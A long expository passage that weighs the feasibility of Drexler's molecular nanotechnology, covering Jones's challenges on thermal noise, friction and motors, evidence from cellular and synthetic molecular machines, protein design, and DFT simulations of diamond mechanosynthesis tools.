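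Richard Jones accepted this part of the argument but doubted it was enough. After a public debate at the University of Nottingham in August 2005, he listed six problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines) and said what research would help resolve each. He told a reader the list was like a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He said he would reject the proposal, grant $2 million for preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

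Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* sets up the thermal noise calculation correctly and that the tip's error can be smaller than an atom. But the rest of the machine moves too. The simulations he had seen, made with software from a company called Nanorex, held the machine still at fixed points, whereas real mountings would wobble as much as the parts they support. If an arm with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre stands on an equally stiff mounting, the two together have a stiffness of 10, and the chance of a serious miss rises by the enormous factor given above.

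Jones also wrote that Drexler had applied the thermal calculation to only one design, the tip of the arm. That was slightly unfair, because the contents list of Drexler's book includes thermal error rates for the sliding rods of a mechanical computer. When a supporter cited new calculations of how accurately a tool must place carbon dimers, Jones welcomed them but replied that they didn't deal with noise in a complex mechanism. Nobody in that discussion produced the simulation he had asked for. Still, designers can do a good deal to reduce thermal motion, since making a rod a fifth thicker doubles its bending stiffness. Rintamaki (2024), a Stanford student preparing to try atom placement himself, worked through the first five chapters of Drexler's book in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* and concluded that positional uncertainty was not the big problem.

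### How often the wrong reaction happens

A tool can be in the right place and still cause the wrong reaction. As with Smalley's objection about reaction paths, the odds depend on Δ*E*, the extra energy the unwanted reaction needs, through the factor e<sup>−Δ*E*/*kT*</sup>. Drexler calculated that his arm could choose between the two ends of a carbon–carbon double bond with an error rate of about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The energy gap needed for those odds at 300 kelvin is

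Δ*E* = *kT* × ln(10<sup>15</sup>) = 0.0259 × 34.5 ≈ 0.9 electronvolts

and every further 0.06 electronvolts makes errors ten times rarer. Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so 0.9 is a large gap but not an exotic one.

If the wrong reaction would happen at a neighbouring site, the arm's stiffness can provide the energy gap, because bending a sufficiently stiff arm by 0.15 nanometres takes about 1.4 electronvolts. Stiffness does much less to prevent a wrong reaction at the right site, such as the workpiece pulling the end off the tool, where the gap depends on the chemistry of the tool and surface. Drexler's figure of one in 10<sup>15</sup> therefore supports the claim that a machine can select a site, but chemists still have to calculate or measure the other gaps for each reaction.

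An error rate this low would leave one mistake in every million machines of a billion atoms each, but a large product would still contain mistakes. If each atom took one operation to place, about one in 6,000 diamond blocks a thousandth of a millimetre across (about 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> atoms each) would contain a mistake, and a kilogram of diamond would have some 50 billion misplaced atoms. "Atomically precise" therefore cannot mean that every atom in a kilogram is where the designer intended, and Drexler allows for this with designs that tolerate faults.

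Finished parts need higher energy barriers than a single operation because they must last for years. Atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10<sup>13</sup> times a second, and each vibration is a chance to slip into another arrangement. At 300 kelvin, atoms would cross a barrier of 0.9 electronvolts every couple of minutes. Drexler asks for barriers of more than 50 times *kT*, about 1.3 electronvolts, which they would cross about once in sixteen years. A machine with a thousand such weak points would still have a fault every six days, so most of its barriers would have to be higher. Strong carbon bonds are well above this level.

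All of these odds get worse quickly as a machine warms up. With a gap of 0.9 electronvolts, errors are about 6,000 times as common at 400 kelvin as at 300.

### Speed, heat and friction

Drexler based his speeds on the scaling argument he had used for the replicator's arm, that smaller parts finish each movement sooner. In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he gave the example of parts spaced a nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres per second, much slower than walking pace. One device could then carry out 100 million reactions a second. Machinery a million times smaller than ordinary machinery would be about a million times as productive for its weight. But the last stage of a nanofactory joins large components at ordinary speeds, which limits the whole factory's output to roughly that of final assembly in a conventional factory.

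Rintamaki lists the book's headline figures and traces most of them to later chapters. Each figure depends on assumptions that the scaling argument does not establish.

| Drexler's figure | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>6</sup> operations per second for each device | Tools can reload and reactions can finish within a microsecond |
| Mechanical parts cycling about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second | Safe speeds do not fall as parts shrink, and drag stays low |
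| A one-kilogram factory making a kilogram in about an hour and giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat | Every stage of assembly keeps pace, and the calculation includes all the important kinds of friction |
| Motors converting more than 10<sup>15</sup> watts per cubic metre | Losses from friction and electrical resistance are negligible |
| Removal of about 10<sup>5</sup> watts from a cubic centimetre | Branching channels can carry a coolant full of tiny packaged particles of ice |

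A heat output of 1.1 kilowatts for an hour is about 4 million joules. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, so this is half an electronvolt per atom, around a seventh of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. In 2015 Drexler suggested that nanofactories might need five or ten times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires. Friction that he had overlooked would add to the heat.

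Jones argued that Drexler had overlooked a lot. Small machines have a large surface area for their volume, and engineers who shrink silicon machinery often find that the parts stick together and fail. Supporters expected that perfectly smooth, clean diamond surfaces would prevent this. Jones agreed that such surfaces should have low friction by ordinary standards. But where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with molecular simulations that Harrison and colleagues published in 1992, he found the estimates "much too low".

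He also questioned whether friction is the right idea for such small parts. Even without dirt or wear, the atoms of two sliding surfaces push and pull on one another, turning some of the energy of their motion into random vibration, which is heat. Jacqueline Krim recalls in Physics World that in 1991 she and colleagues slid layers of krypton one atom thick over gold and measured friction caused by such vibrations.

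Supporters have a good answer to the problem of sticking. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler analysed it in 1987 by considering the symmetry of bearings. Suppose a ring of 13 atoms turns inside a ring of 17. Because the numbers share no common factor, the atoms never all line up at once. As the inner ring turns, some atoms climb over their neighbours while others slide down, and the forces nearly cancel. The energy rises and falls 221 times in each turn, but only very slightly. Such a bearing should start turning easily, although it can still lose energy to vibration once it moves.

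In *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) estimated this leakage from simulations at 300 kelvin. They studied a pair of nested carbon nanotubes and a hypothetical joint that turns on single carbon bonds inside a rigid diamondoid housing. The hypothetical joint had a drag coefficient of 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup> kg m<sup>2</sup> s<sup>−1</sup>, so at a billion turns a second it would lose only about one five-thousandth of *kT* per turn. If the simulation is right, some molecular joints could have extremely low drag. But this joint avoids most of the sliding contact that worried Jones, so his point about the estimates for sliding surfaces still stands.

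One of Jones's readers suggested running the machines more slowly. If drag is proportional to speed, so is the energy lost in each operation. A factory with a hundred times the expected drag could then run at a hundredth of the speed and lose no more energy per kilogram than expected, but it would take about four days to copy itself instead of an hour. Drexler's performance figures would be wrong, but the factory would still be remarkable. Slowing down would not help parts that seize. Rintamaki regards friction as the main worry about nanomachines, and notes that people who studied mechanical computing after 1992 found kinds of friction that Drexler had not anticipated.

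### Surfaces, motors and a clean interior

Jones first questioned whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers drew the gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Experiments on clean surfaces show that this assumption is often wrong, because surface atoms rearrange into lower-energy structures. Jones cited work showing that some small diamond clusters form an outer layer of graphite-like carbon, and the proposed parts have a lot of surface and many strained bonds.

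A part can last without having the lowest possible energy. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because a high energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite. Hydrogen atoms attached to the surface also help by using up spare bonds that would otherwise make the atoms rearrange. Adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond structure covered in hydrogen, melts at about 270 degrees Celsius without turning into graphite.

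This is good evidence for compact parts covered in hydrogen, but weaker evidence for thin or strained ones. Jones accepted that parts might last without being in their most stable form, and he told a reader that he expected limits on unusual shapes more than on the number of atoms. He asked for quantum-mechanical calculations on some actual machine parts, and chemists could do these for small parts.

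Jones found the motor design even less complete. Drexler's motor works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, with electric charge moving onto a rotor and pulling it round. The charge has to cross a narrow gap by quantum tunnelling, because metal surfaces that touched would probably stick. Jones objected that Drexler had not specified the materials, that metal surfaces might rearrange, and that tunnelling depends strongly on distance. The current typically changes about tenfold for each tenth of a nanometre change in the gap, so thermal movement of 0.02 nanometres would change it by about half. A motor could probably average out such fluctuations, but only if the gap never closed.

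A motor that converted 10<sup>15</sup> watts per cubic metre and wasted 1 per cent would produce a hundred times as much heat as Drexler's cooling system could remove from the same volume. Motors running at full power could therefore fill only about a hundredth of a machine's volume, which is a minor restriction because they are so small. Early machines might not need motors at all. Freitas and Merkle describe arms that receive power and instructions from outside, for example as pulses of sound, through receivers about 10 nanometres across. This removes one obstacle to building a first machine, but it doesn't show that Drexler's motor would work.

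Reactive tools need an interior almost free of stray molecules, which Drexler calls a eutactic environment. Jones accepted that a machine could work there but asked how materials would get in without letting in water and oxygen. *Nanosystems* sketches a set of rotating wheels with pockets that fit the wanted molecule. Living cells have selective pumps, but Jones argued that these depend on flexible parts and make too many mistakes. He asked for a rigid design that would exclude oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency".

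No pump could meet that standard. When a reader proposed a filter, Jones himself replied that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis. A better question is how much contamination the machine can tolerate. Drexler proposed passing molecules through several sorting stages in a row. If each stage lets through one in a thousand unwanted molecules, five stages reduce contamination by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> and ten by 10<sup>30</sup>, provided that a molecule which gets past one stage is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is a strong reply to the objection about purity, but leaks and blocked pockets would break the assumption, and Drexler gave no atom-by-atom design for a stage.

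### From parts to a working system

Jones's last challenge was how to get from present technology to the first machine. He described two proposals: Freitas wanted to develop scanning probe microscopes until they could build with diamond directly, while Drexler still favoured starting with soft machines, as in his 1981 plan. Jones thought the microscope route faced formidable experimental difficulties. He doubted Drexler's route because soft and hard machines need incompatible environments and different design principles.

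*Nanosystems* outlines a route to the factory. Drexler worked backwards from it through simpler and softer machines to something chemists might make. The route starts with blocks that assemble themselves in solution, followed by machines that place small building blocks, also in solution. Sealed interiors and diamondoid materials come only after that. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the change could be gradual. Machines in solution could carry some of their materials mechanically while still relying on random motion to orient the molecules, and designers could use less solvent as the machinery improved. He had not written extensively about this transition. Chris Phoenix and Tihamer Toth-Fejel were exploring another intermediate material, small cubic molecules of silicon and oxygen with organic groups attached. These proposals make the transition look less abrupt, but Jones's request for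 a concrete plan is the challenge that has been answered least well.

Calculation can show that a proposed part is consistent with known physics even if no one knows how to build it. The thermal formula shows this for a stiff arm, and the reply about symmetry shows it for a bearing that turns easily. So heat and sticking need not defeat every such machine. Jones's list includes no physical law that would forbid a nanofactory, and he framed his objections as questions for research.

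It is harder to show that a whole factory would work, because its parts have to work together. Suppose each of the 49 parts in Drexler's arm had an independent 99 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them would work is 0.99<sup>49</sup>, or about 61 per cent, and a factory would need many other mechanisms besides arms. Drexler could fairly reply, as he did to Smalley, that when one option fails, designers should choose another. But the book seldom specifies complex systems in full, which Rintamaki thinks damaged its reputation among scientists. Even Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a supporter's attempt to fill in the larger system, calls earlier theoretical answers about practical use "incomplete and fragmentary".

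Safety margins protect only against errors in quantities the designer has included, such as a stiffness that turns out to be half the calculated value. A designer can't choose a margin for a process nobody has thought of. Rintamaki concludes that simulations can show that a design will fail, but only experiments can show that one will work. This is too strict as a general rule, since engineers trust calculations about new bridges. But they trust them because the same methods have been tested on existing bridges, and nobody has built a diamondoid gear on which to test Drexler's methods. The same problem weakens the rocket comparison, because chemists had already measured the energy of the fuels when Tsiolkovsky made his calculations.

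Drexler's supporters have accepted much of this in practice. The Nanofactory Collaboration has kept a list of unsolved technical problems since 2001 and added the concerns that Moriarty raised in 2005 and Jones in 2006. It calls the list lengthy and "almost certainly incomplete".

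## The evidence from living cells and artificial molecular machines

Nobody has built a diamondoid gear, but every living cell contains working molecular machines. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology have relied on this fact since Drexler's 1981 paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is short:

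1. Cells contain machines made of molecules, and some of these machines follow stored instructions.
2. With these machines, a cell takes in raw materials and energy and makes another cell.
3. Anything that exists is physically possible.
4. Therefore physical law permits programmable molecular machinery that copies itself.

This argument is sound. Freitas and Merkle recall that early critics expected heat or quantum effects to rule out molecular machines of any kind, and the existence of cells shows that they were wrong. People also cite cells to support the bolder conclusions that engineers could build better molecular machines than life has, and that they could build stiff, dry ones from materials like diamond. The claim about better machines needs a further argument about the limits of evolution, and biology offers no example of a diamond machine.

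### What a cell's machines can do

The ribosome reads a copy of a gene and adds one amino acid to a growing protein for every three letters. In the bacterium *E. coli* it adds 12 to 21 a second, according to *Peptide chain elongation rate*, an entry in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. An amino acid has roughly ten to twenty-five atoms, so a ribosome handles a few hundred atoms a second. In the same database, *Canonical ribosomal error rate* gives five mistakes per 10,000 amino acids, and *Observed error rates in translation* gives a range from one in 20,000 to about one in 300. At five per 10,000, a chain of 300 amino acids has an 86 per cent chance (0.9995<sup>300</sup>) of containing no mistakes.

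Cells have rotary motors too. Asimov Press' *Fast Biology* describes how Japanese researchers measured the speed of ATP synthase, the machine that makes the cell's main fuel molecule, ATP. They fixed it to a surface, attached a gold bead 40 nanometres wide and filmed the bead at 8,000 frames a second. The motor turned 134 times a second.

| | Living cells | Drexler's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly speed of one device | 12 to 21 amino acids a second | 10<sup>6</sup> operations a second |
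| Mistakes | About 5 in 10<sup>4</sup> amino acids | About 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> operations |
| Speed of moving parts | 134 turns a second (ATP synthase) | About 10<sup>9</sup> cycles a second |
| Time to double | 20 to 40 minutes (*E. coli*), 2 to 20 hours (algae) | 17 minutes (assembler), about an hour (nanofactory) |

Cells therefore support Drexler's replication times much better than his figures for individual machines. A fast-growing bacterium makes up for slow ribosomes by having tens of thousands of them. Algae grow more slowly than bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain in just over two. But algae need only light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, whereas *E. coli* doubles in twenty minutes only in a rich broth. So a replicator doesn't need specially prepared ingredients, although a shortage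 of one element, often iron, can stop algae from growing.

Cells also show that a machine can be accurate without being stiff. In his 1981 paper, Drexler cited an error rate of about one in 10<sup>11</sup> letters for DNA copying in some organisms. Cells achieve such rates by finding and correcting mistakes. The final error rate is roughly the initial rate multiplied by the fraction of mistakes that the check misses. If a machine makes one mistake in 10<sup>5</sup> steps and its check misses one in a thousand, the final error rate is one in 10<sup>8</sup>. Drexler's later arm would have to get most of its accuracy from stiffness, so biology doesn't test the error rate projected for it.

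The ribosome can make an enormous range of molecules, since even a short chain of 100 amino acids has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences, but it makes only chains of amino acids. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins can go on to make other things. Some proteins help calcium and phosphate crystallise into bone, and others prepare the small molecules that link up into lignin, the tough, heavily cross-linked material in wood.

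These examples show that soft machinery can produce hard materials. They are weaker evidence for mechanosynthesis, because in both cases the cell does not control where individual atoms go. Lignin's units join in a largely random pattern, and bone mineral crystallizes wherever the surrounding protein and fluid allow it. Cells make proteins to an exact plan, but no known organism builds a strong solid by putting each atom where its instructions specify.

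### Whether engineers could improve on life

Drexler argued in 1981 that the absence of better molecular machines in organisms doesn't show that such machines are impossible. The same reasoning would prove that bone is a better structural material than graphite composite and that nerves transmit signals faster than wires. Organisms have only what could evolve "in small steps", each of which had to be useful or at least harmless.

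Yudkowsky and Soares add some numbers. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* it takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. A design that needs several changes at once does far worse. If five genes are useful only together and each is present in a tenth of the population, one individual in 100,000 will have all five, and its offspring will mostly lose the combination.

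The figures for evolution's speed apply better to large animals than to molecular machines. Bacteria can go through a generation in half an hour, so even in a population of a billion the same mutation would take only about a month to spread. Evolution has had more than three billion years to adjust the parts of microbes, so the difficulty of making several changes at once explains any remaining faults better than slowness does. A molecular arm that places atoms, for example, would be useless until most of it existed. Freely turning wheels are useful and simple, yet they seem to have evolved only three times, in ATP synthase and in the swimming motors of bacteria and of archaea, another group of microbes.

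The need to evolve may also explain why life uses soft materials. A protein is a chain with strong bonds along its length, but mostly weak attractions keep it folded, each perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as strong as a carbon–carbon bond. A small change to the chain therefore often gives a slightly different protein that still works, which natural selection can keep or discard. Evolution would have fewer small variations to try with a block of tightly bonded atoms. If this is right, life's success with protein does not show that it is the best material for an engineer, who can plan several changes together.

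There is also direct evidence that cells fall short of physical limits. The mutation rate per DNA letter varies about a thousandfold between species, which would be strange if selection had pushed all of them to the greatest accuracy physics allows. It is much less clear how far engineers could surpass living cells. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across. Filled to 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. This comparison assumes that someone can make the vessel, which is what the debate is about.

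A machine can outperform a living thing at one task without matching it at others. An aircraft, for example, carries far more than a bird but cannot reproduce. Engineers could quite plausibly make molecular machines that are stronger or faster than proteins. Making one that survives and multiplies in the open better than algae would be much harder, because it would have to find its own materials, repair itself and cope with weather and predators.

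### Jones's case for soft machines

Richard Jones draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology. In his book *Soft Machines*, as quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he accepted that cells give "a proof in principle" of a nanotechnology in which molecular machines manipulate matter precisely, and added that there may be more than one way to reach it. In his 2004 Physics World article, *The future of nanotechnology*, he argued that soft materials and biological designs were the most likely way, and that Drexler's rigid machines broke no physical law but were the least likely to deliver results.

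His reasons come from how physics changes with size. A very small object in water has almost no momentum compared with the drag on it, so a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Water molecules constantly knock it about (Brownian motion), and surfaces that touch tend to stick. Cells use all of these effects, which engineers usually treat as nuisances. Parts with matching sticky surfaces drift together and assemble themselves, and random motion carries supplies around without pipes or conveyors.

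Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres in nerve cells, shows how a machine can make use of random motion. It has two feet and takes up to 200 steps a second. While one foot grips the fibre, heat throws the other about until it finds the next foothold. The energy from a molecule of ATP makes a forward step much likelier than a backward one. If each step uses an amount of energy Δ*G*, forward steps can outnumber backward ones by at most

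e<sup>Δ*G*/*kT*</sup>

to one. ATP in a cell supplies about 20 times *kT*, which sets the limit at nearly 500 million to one, although real motors fall well short of it. The machine needs no stiffness to resist the shaking, because it only has to bias the result.

This is a strong argument about machines that work in warm water, such as the tiny bloodstream robots described in popular articles. It is weaker against a nanofactory that works in a sealed vacuum, where there is no water to cause drag or bombard the parts, though heat still makes the parts vibrate and clean surfaces can still stick. Evolution could have tried almost nothing but soft designs, so their success is little evidence about whether stiff ones would work.

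Even the soft machinery in cells moves some things directly instead of letting them drift. A contributor to *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Jones's views, pointed out that the time a molecule takes to drift somewhere grows with the square of the distance, so drifting ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. Over long distances, where drifting is too slow, cells use kinesin or electrical signals instead.

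Jones thought evolution had already optimised life for nanoscale physics, and said he would be very surprised if engineers could do better. That seems too confident, given how many designs evolution could not reach. His practical advice has held up better. In *The slow road to digital matter*, which he wrote on Soft Machines twenty years after listing six challenges, he found little progress on the challenges, while soft approaches had produced working laboratory devices and the particles that carry messenger RNA in some covid vaccines.

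### Machines that people have built

Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular machines that included a rotary motor. Light twists one of the motor's double bonds, and bulky groups on its two halves then slip past each other and keep it from turning back. Repeating these steps twice completes a full turn. The motor keeps turning in one direction for as long as it has light and warmth.

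In 2016 Salma Kassem, David Leigh and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported a synthetic molecular arm that moves a cargo molecule between two sites on a molecular platform. Adding one set of chemicals makes the arm grip the cargo through a sulphur–sulphur bond, another swings it to the other side, and a third makes it let go. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the cargo molecules reached the intended site without coming loose into the liquid. The arm can therefore pick up a molecule and put it down elsewhere, which Smalley's sticky-fingers argument suggested would often be impossible. But the chemists operated all the arms in a flask at once, each arm had only two positions, and the cargo did not become part of a product.

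DNA has allowed more elaborate devices because the rules for pairing its letters are simple. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) describes DNA origami, in which a long strand acts as a scaffold and many short strands act as staples. Each staple matches two separate stretches of the scaffold and pulls them together, so the choice of staples determines the shape. Software now works out the staple sequences and predicts how much the structure will bend. Designers can also extend a staple to hold a protein or another molecule at a chosen place.

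In 2010 Hongzhou Gu, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues built what they called an assembly line on a DNA origami track. A DNA walker passed three stations, each of which could hand over a gold particle or keep it, so the line could make 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 different products. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger, Friedrich Simmel and colleagues used computer-controlled electric fields to swing a DNA arm 25 nanometres long between chosen positions within milliseconds. These devices can be programmed to position whole particles and molecules, which they hold by DNA pairing, but their structures are far too floppy to select one atom on a diamond surface.

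Bradford and colleagues contrast this field with "hard nanotechnology", which they think has had little success in producing the working machines its founders imagined. That describes the results fairly, but it doesn't quite refute Drexler, because his 1981 plan began with soft machines in water.

### The route that starts with proteins

Drexler's plan first required people to design proteins, which nobody could do in 1981. The field was so new that fewer than 30 papers had used the phrase "protein engineering" by 1986, according to a database search reported in *Protein engineering*. Drexler expected design to be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, partly because designers have a vast choice of sequences. He also reasoned that designers can choose sequences that fold in an obvious way, whereas natural proteins collect mutations that make their folding less stable and less predictable,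 because natural selection removes a mutation only when it does real harm.

Drexler was right that protein design would come before reliable structure prediction. In 2003, David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, seventeen years before the AI system AlphaFold 2 could predict most natural protein structures well. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold.

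Protein design has since become much faster. As *Understanding the strengths and limitations of recombinant protein studies* explains, one AI model now generates a backbone that meets a requirement, such as holding a metal atom in a certain position, and another finds an amino acid sequence likely to fold into it. Researchers can design binding proteins, symmetric assemblies and the active sites of enzymes in large numbers, and laboratory testing is now the slow part. In 2025 Anna Lauko, Baker and colleagues reported enzymes designed from scratch that cut a chemical bond in several steps, as natural enzymes of the same type do.

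Machines are harder to design than single proteins. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* describes 26 designs for protein rings that could turn around a protein axle. All 26 were soluble, and six had the size expected of a correctly assembled ring. Some of the assembled ring-and-axle pairs could sit at different angles of rotation, but they had no fuel or mechanism to turn them in one direction. Designers have therefore made the parts of a simple machine, and natural proteins show that much more capable ones are possible.

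The evidence does not extend to the next stage of the plan, in which protein machines build the stiffer second generation. Drexler argued that chemists already made small rigid cages and rings, that enzymes can shield a reaction from water, and that a machine able to control where each reaction occurs could "doubtless" join small pieces into large ones.

Each part of that argument has some support. Enzymes can even be altered to make bonds that no known organism makes. In 2016 Jennifer Kan, Frances Arnold and colleagues modified a bacterial protein until it joined carbon to silicon efficiently. Its products were small molecules, however. Nobody has shown a protein or DNA machine joining rigid blocks in a planned three-dimensional arrangement to make a stiff part that works in another machine. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "almost certainly possible" for genetically encoded machines to manipulate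 individual atoms and build things other than protein, but they cite no demonstration and describe no sequence of reactions that would do it.

A first demonstration could be modest, perhaps a part made of a hundred blocks. If each block needed one transfer and the machine matched the Manchester arm's best success rate of 85 per cent, only about one part in eleven million would be perfect. At the ribosome's usual error rate, 95 per cent of the parts would be perfect.

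## Computer simulations of building diamond atom by atom

No known organism builds diamond to a plan, so we can't learn from living cells whether a tool could place carbon atoms at chosen positions on a diamond surface. Freitas, Merkle and a few colleagues tried to find out by simulating the reactions. The Nanofactory Collaboration's publications page lists thirteen such journal papers from 2003 to 2013. They are the most direct reply to Smalley's objection that pushing molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction.

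### What the computer calculates

Physicists cannot solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a tool and a surface, because every electron repels all the others. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, calculates energy from the density of electrons at each point in space instead of tracking how each electron responds to every other. The results would be exact if physicists knew the full formula connecting density to energy, but they know most of it and approximate the rest.

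A DFT calculation gives the total energy of one arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. To follow a reaction, researchers hold the tool at a series of heights above the surface, let the other atoms settle at each height, and plot the energy. The highest point on the plot marks the reaction's energy barrier.

That procedure leaves out heat, so researchers also run molecular dynamics simulations. They give the atoms random velocities suited to a chosen temperature, then repeatedly calculate the forces and let every atom move for a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds). A thousand repetitions cover one picosecond, in which an atom in a solid vibrates about ten times.

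### Placing one pair of carbon atoms

In 2002 Merkle and Freitas proposed a tool for placing a carbon dimer (a pair of bonded carbon atoms) on diamond. The tool is three fused adamantane cages in which two silicon or germanium atoms replace carbon atoms at the tip, and the dimer bridges these two atoms. Carbon usually bonds more weakly to silicon or germanium than to carbon. Merkle and Freitas therefore hoped that once the dimer had attached to the diamond, pulling the tool away would break the dimer's bonds to the tool before its bonds to the diamond.

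David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle tested this in 2004. Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a patent on making such tools, describes the study at length. The model had about 250 atoms, 200 of which formed a slab of diamond with no hydrogen on its upper face. Calculating where the atoms settled for a single tool height took about a day on eight computers, and the whole study used more than 50,000 processor-hours.

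The computational physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, compares the operation to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away. The energies, in electronvolts, show why this is awkward:

| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released when the dimer bonds to the diamond | 3.53 | 3.69 |
| Needed to lift the tool and take the dimer back | 3.53 | 3.69 |
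| Needed to lift the tool and leave the dimer | 5.38 | 4.35 |
| Extra cost of leaving it | 1.85 | 0.66 |
| Dimers left behind in simulated attempts | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Lowering the tool is easy, but lifting it takes less energy if the dimer comes away with it than if the dimer stays behind. Mann and colleagues had not expected this, and concluded that the tools were "more efficient at removing dimers than depositing them."

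The success rates in the last row are much less certain than the energies. One success in five attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 66 per cent (a 90 per cent confidence interval). A silicon tool that worked 45 per cent of the time would still fail all five attempts one time in twenty. The simulations therefore can't show that germanium works better than silicon, although the energies favour it.

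Mann and colleagues attributed the one success to the model's internal energy of about 17 electronvolts, far more than the extra 0.66 needed to leave the dimer on the diamond. titotal asked where the 17 electronvolts came from. The figure is close to the total heat in a model of this size, since 250 atoms, each moving in three directions, hold about 750 × *kT*, or 19 electronvolts, at room temperature. But that heat is spread across hundreds of vibrations. If the dimer had time to reach thermal equilibrium, the chance of finding it on the diamond would be about e<sup>−0.66/0.026</sup>, or one in 100 billion.

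The pull probably matters more than the heat. When an arm pulls hard, the bonds that reach their breaking point first break, even if other bonds would take less total energy to break, because the arm supplies the extra energy. The outcome can therefore depend on how fast the tool rises, and in these simulations it rose extremely fast. A tool that moves even a tenth of a nanometre in a picosecond is travelling at 100 metres per second, a thousand times the speed of the parts in Drexler's factory.

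Peng, Freitas and colleagues got a better result in a later study, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006). They simulated the lifting in steps and found that the germanium tool worked at temperatures up to 300 kelvin. The silicon tool was uncontrollable at 300 kelvin but worked at 80. titotal found it "very weird and unlikely" that the dimer would go to the higher-energy position every time, but was unsure how such simulations treat mechanical force. The result is possible because the arm does work on the dimer. Both studies used the same kind of DFT, so the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers moved the tool. Neither study moved it at a realistic speed.

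A different tool might avoid the problem. *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005), by Damian Allis and Drexler, describes a stiff hydrocarbon that holds the dimer by strained bonds. Transferring the dimer relieves the strain and, in their calculations, releases at least 1.6 electronvolts on average. The unfavourable energies therefore come from the silicon and germanium tools, not from dimer placement in general. However, a tool that releases the dimer so readily is harder to load, because the loading reaction has to supply the energy that the transfer later releases.

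### Misplaced dimers and empty tools

Even a tool that released its dimer every time would still have to put it in the right place. The first dimer on a bare diamond surface has one wrong resting position, and a barrier of only 0.01 electronvolts separates that from the right one, so heat corrects the mistake at once. When Peng, Freitas and Merkle added a second dimer beside the first, they found nineteen wrong positions, five of them stable at room temperature. To escape from the worst, the dimer would have to cross barriers of 0.85 and 1.82 electronvolts, so the defect would be effectively permanent. A third dimer had thirty-five wrong positions, ten of them in deep energy wells.

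The tool has to place the atoms of the second dimer to within 0.054 to 0.066 nanometres to avoid the nearest defect. In Mann's simulations, heat moved the dimer by up to 0.046 nanometres on a germanium tool and 0.031 on a silicon one, not counting vibration in the arm that holds the tool. titotal describes the tip as stable enough for the purpose, but the patent describes the accuracy at room temperature as "only marginally adequate".

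An empty tool also needs a new dimer. Mann and colleagues proposed supplying acetylene, a molecule with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, and then using another tool to remove the hydrogen. The acetylene has to cross an energy barrier of 1.49 electronvolts to attach to the germanium tool. At the rate they calculated, a single tool in acetylene gas at twice atmospheric pressure would take about 65 million years to pick up a molecule at room temperature, but seven minutes at 600 kelvin.

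Once loaded, the tools also damage each other. One tool can pull two hydrogen atoms off its neighbour across a barrier of only 0.48 electronvolts, which heat overcomes easily at room temperature. Loaded tools therefore could not be kept together in a flask, though a factory could keep them apart by fixing each to its own arm. Oxygen and nitrogen would ruin them too. The patent estimates that a tool at 77 kelvin would last a thousand seconds on average if the pressure of stray oxygen stayed below about 10<sup>−8</sup> torr, a pressure that laboratory vacuum chambers have achieved for decades.

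### Moriarty and Phoenix on finding, aligning and checking the tool

In late 2004 Chris Phoenix asked Philip Moriarty to expand on criticisms he had made of molecular nanotechnology at a public event in London. Moriarty replied with an eight-page letter, which Richard Jones introduced in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines. By the end of January 2005 the correspondence had reached 56 pages. They discussed what an experimenter would have to do before any of the simulated reactions could begin.

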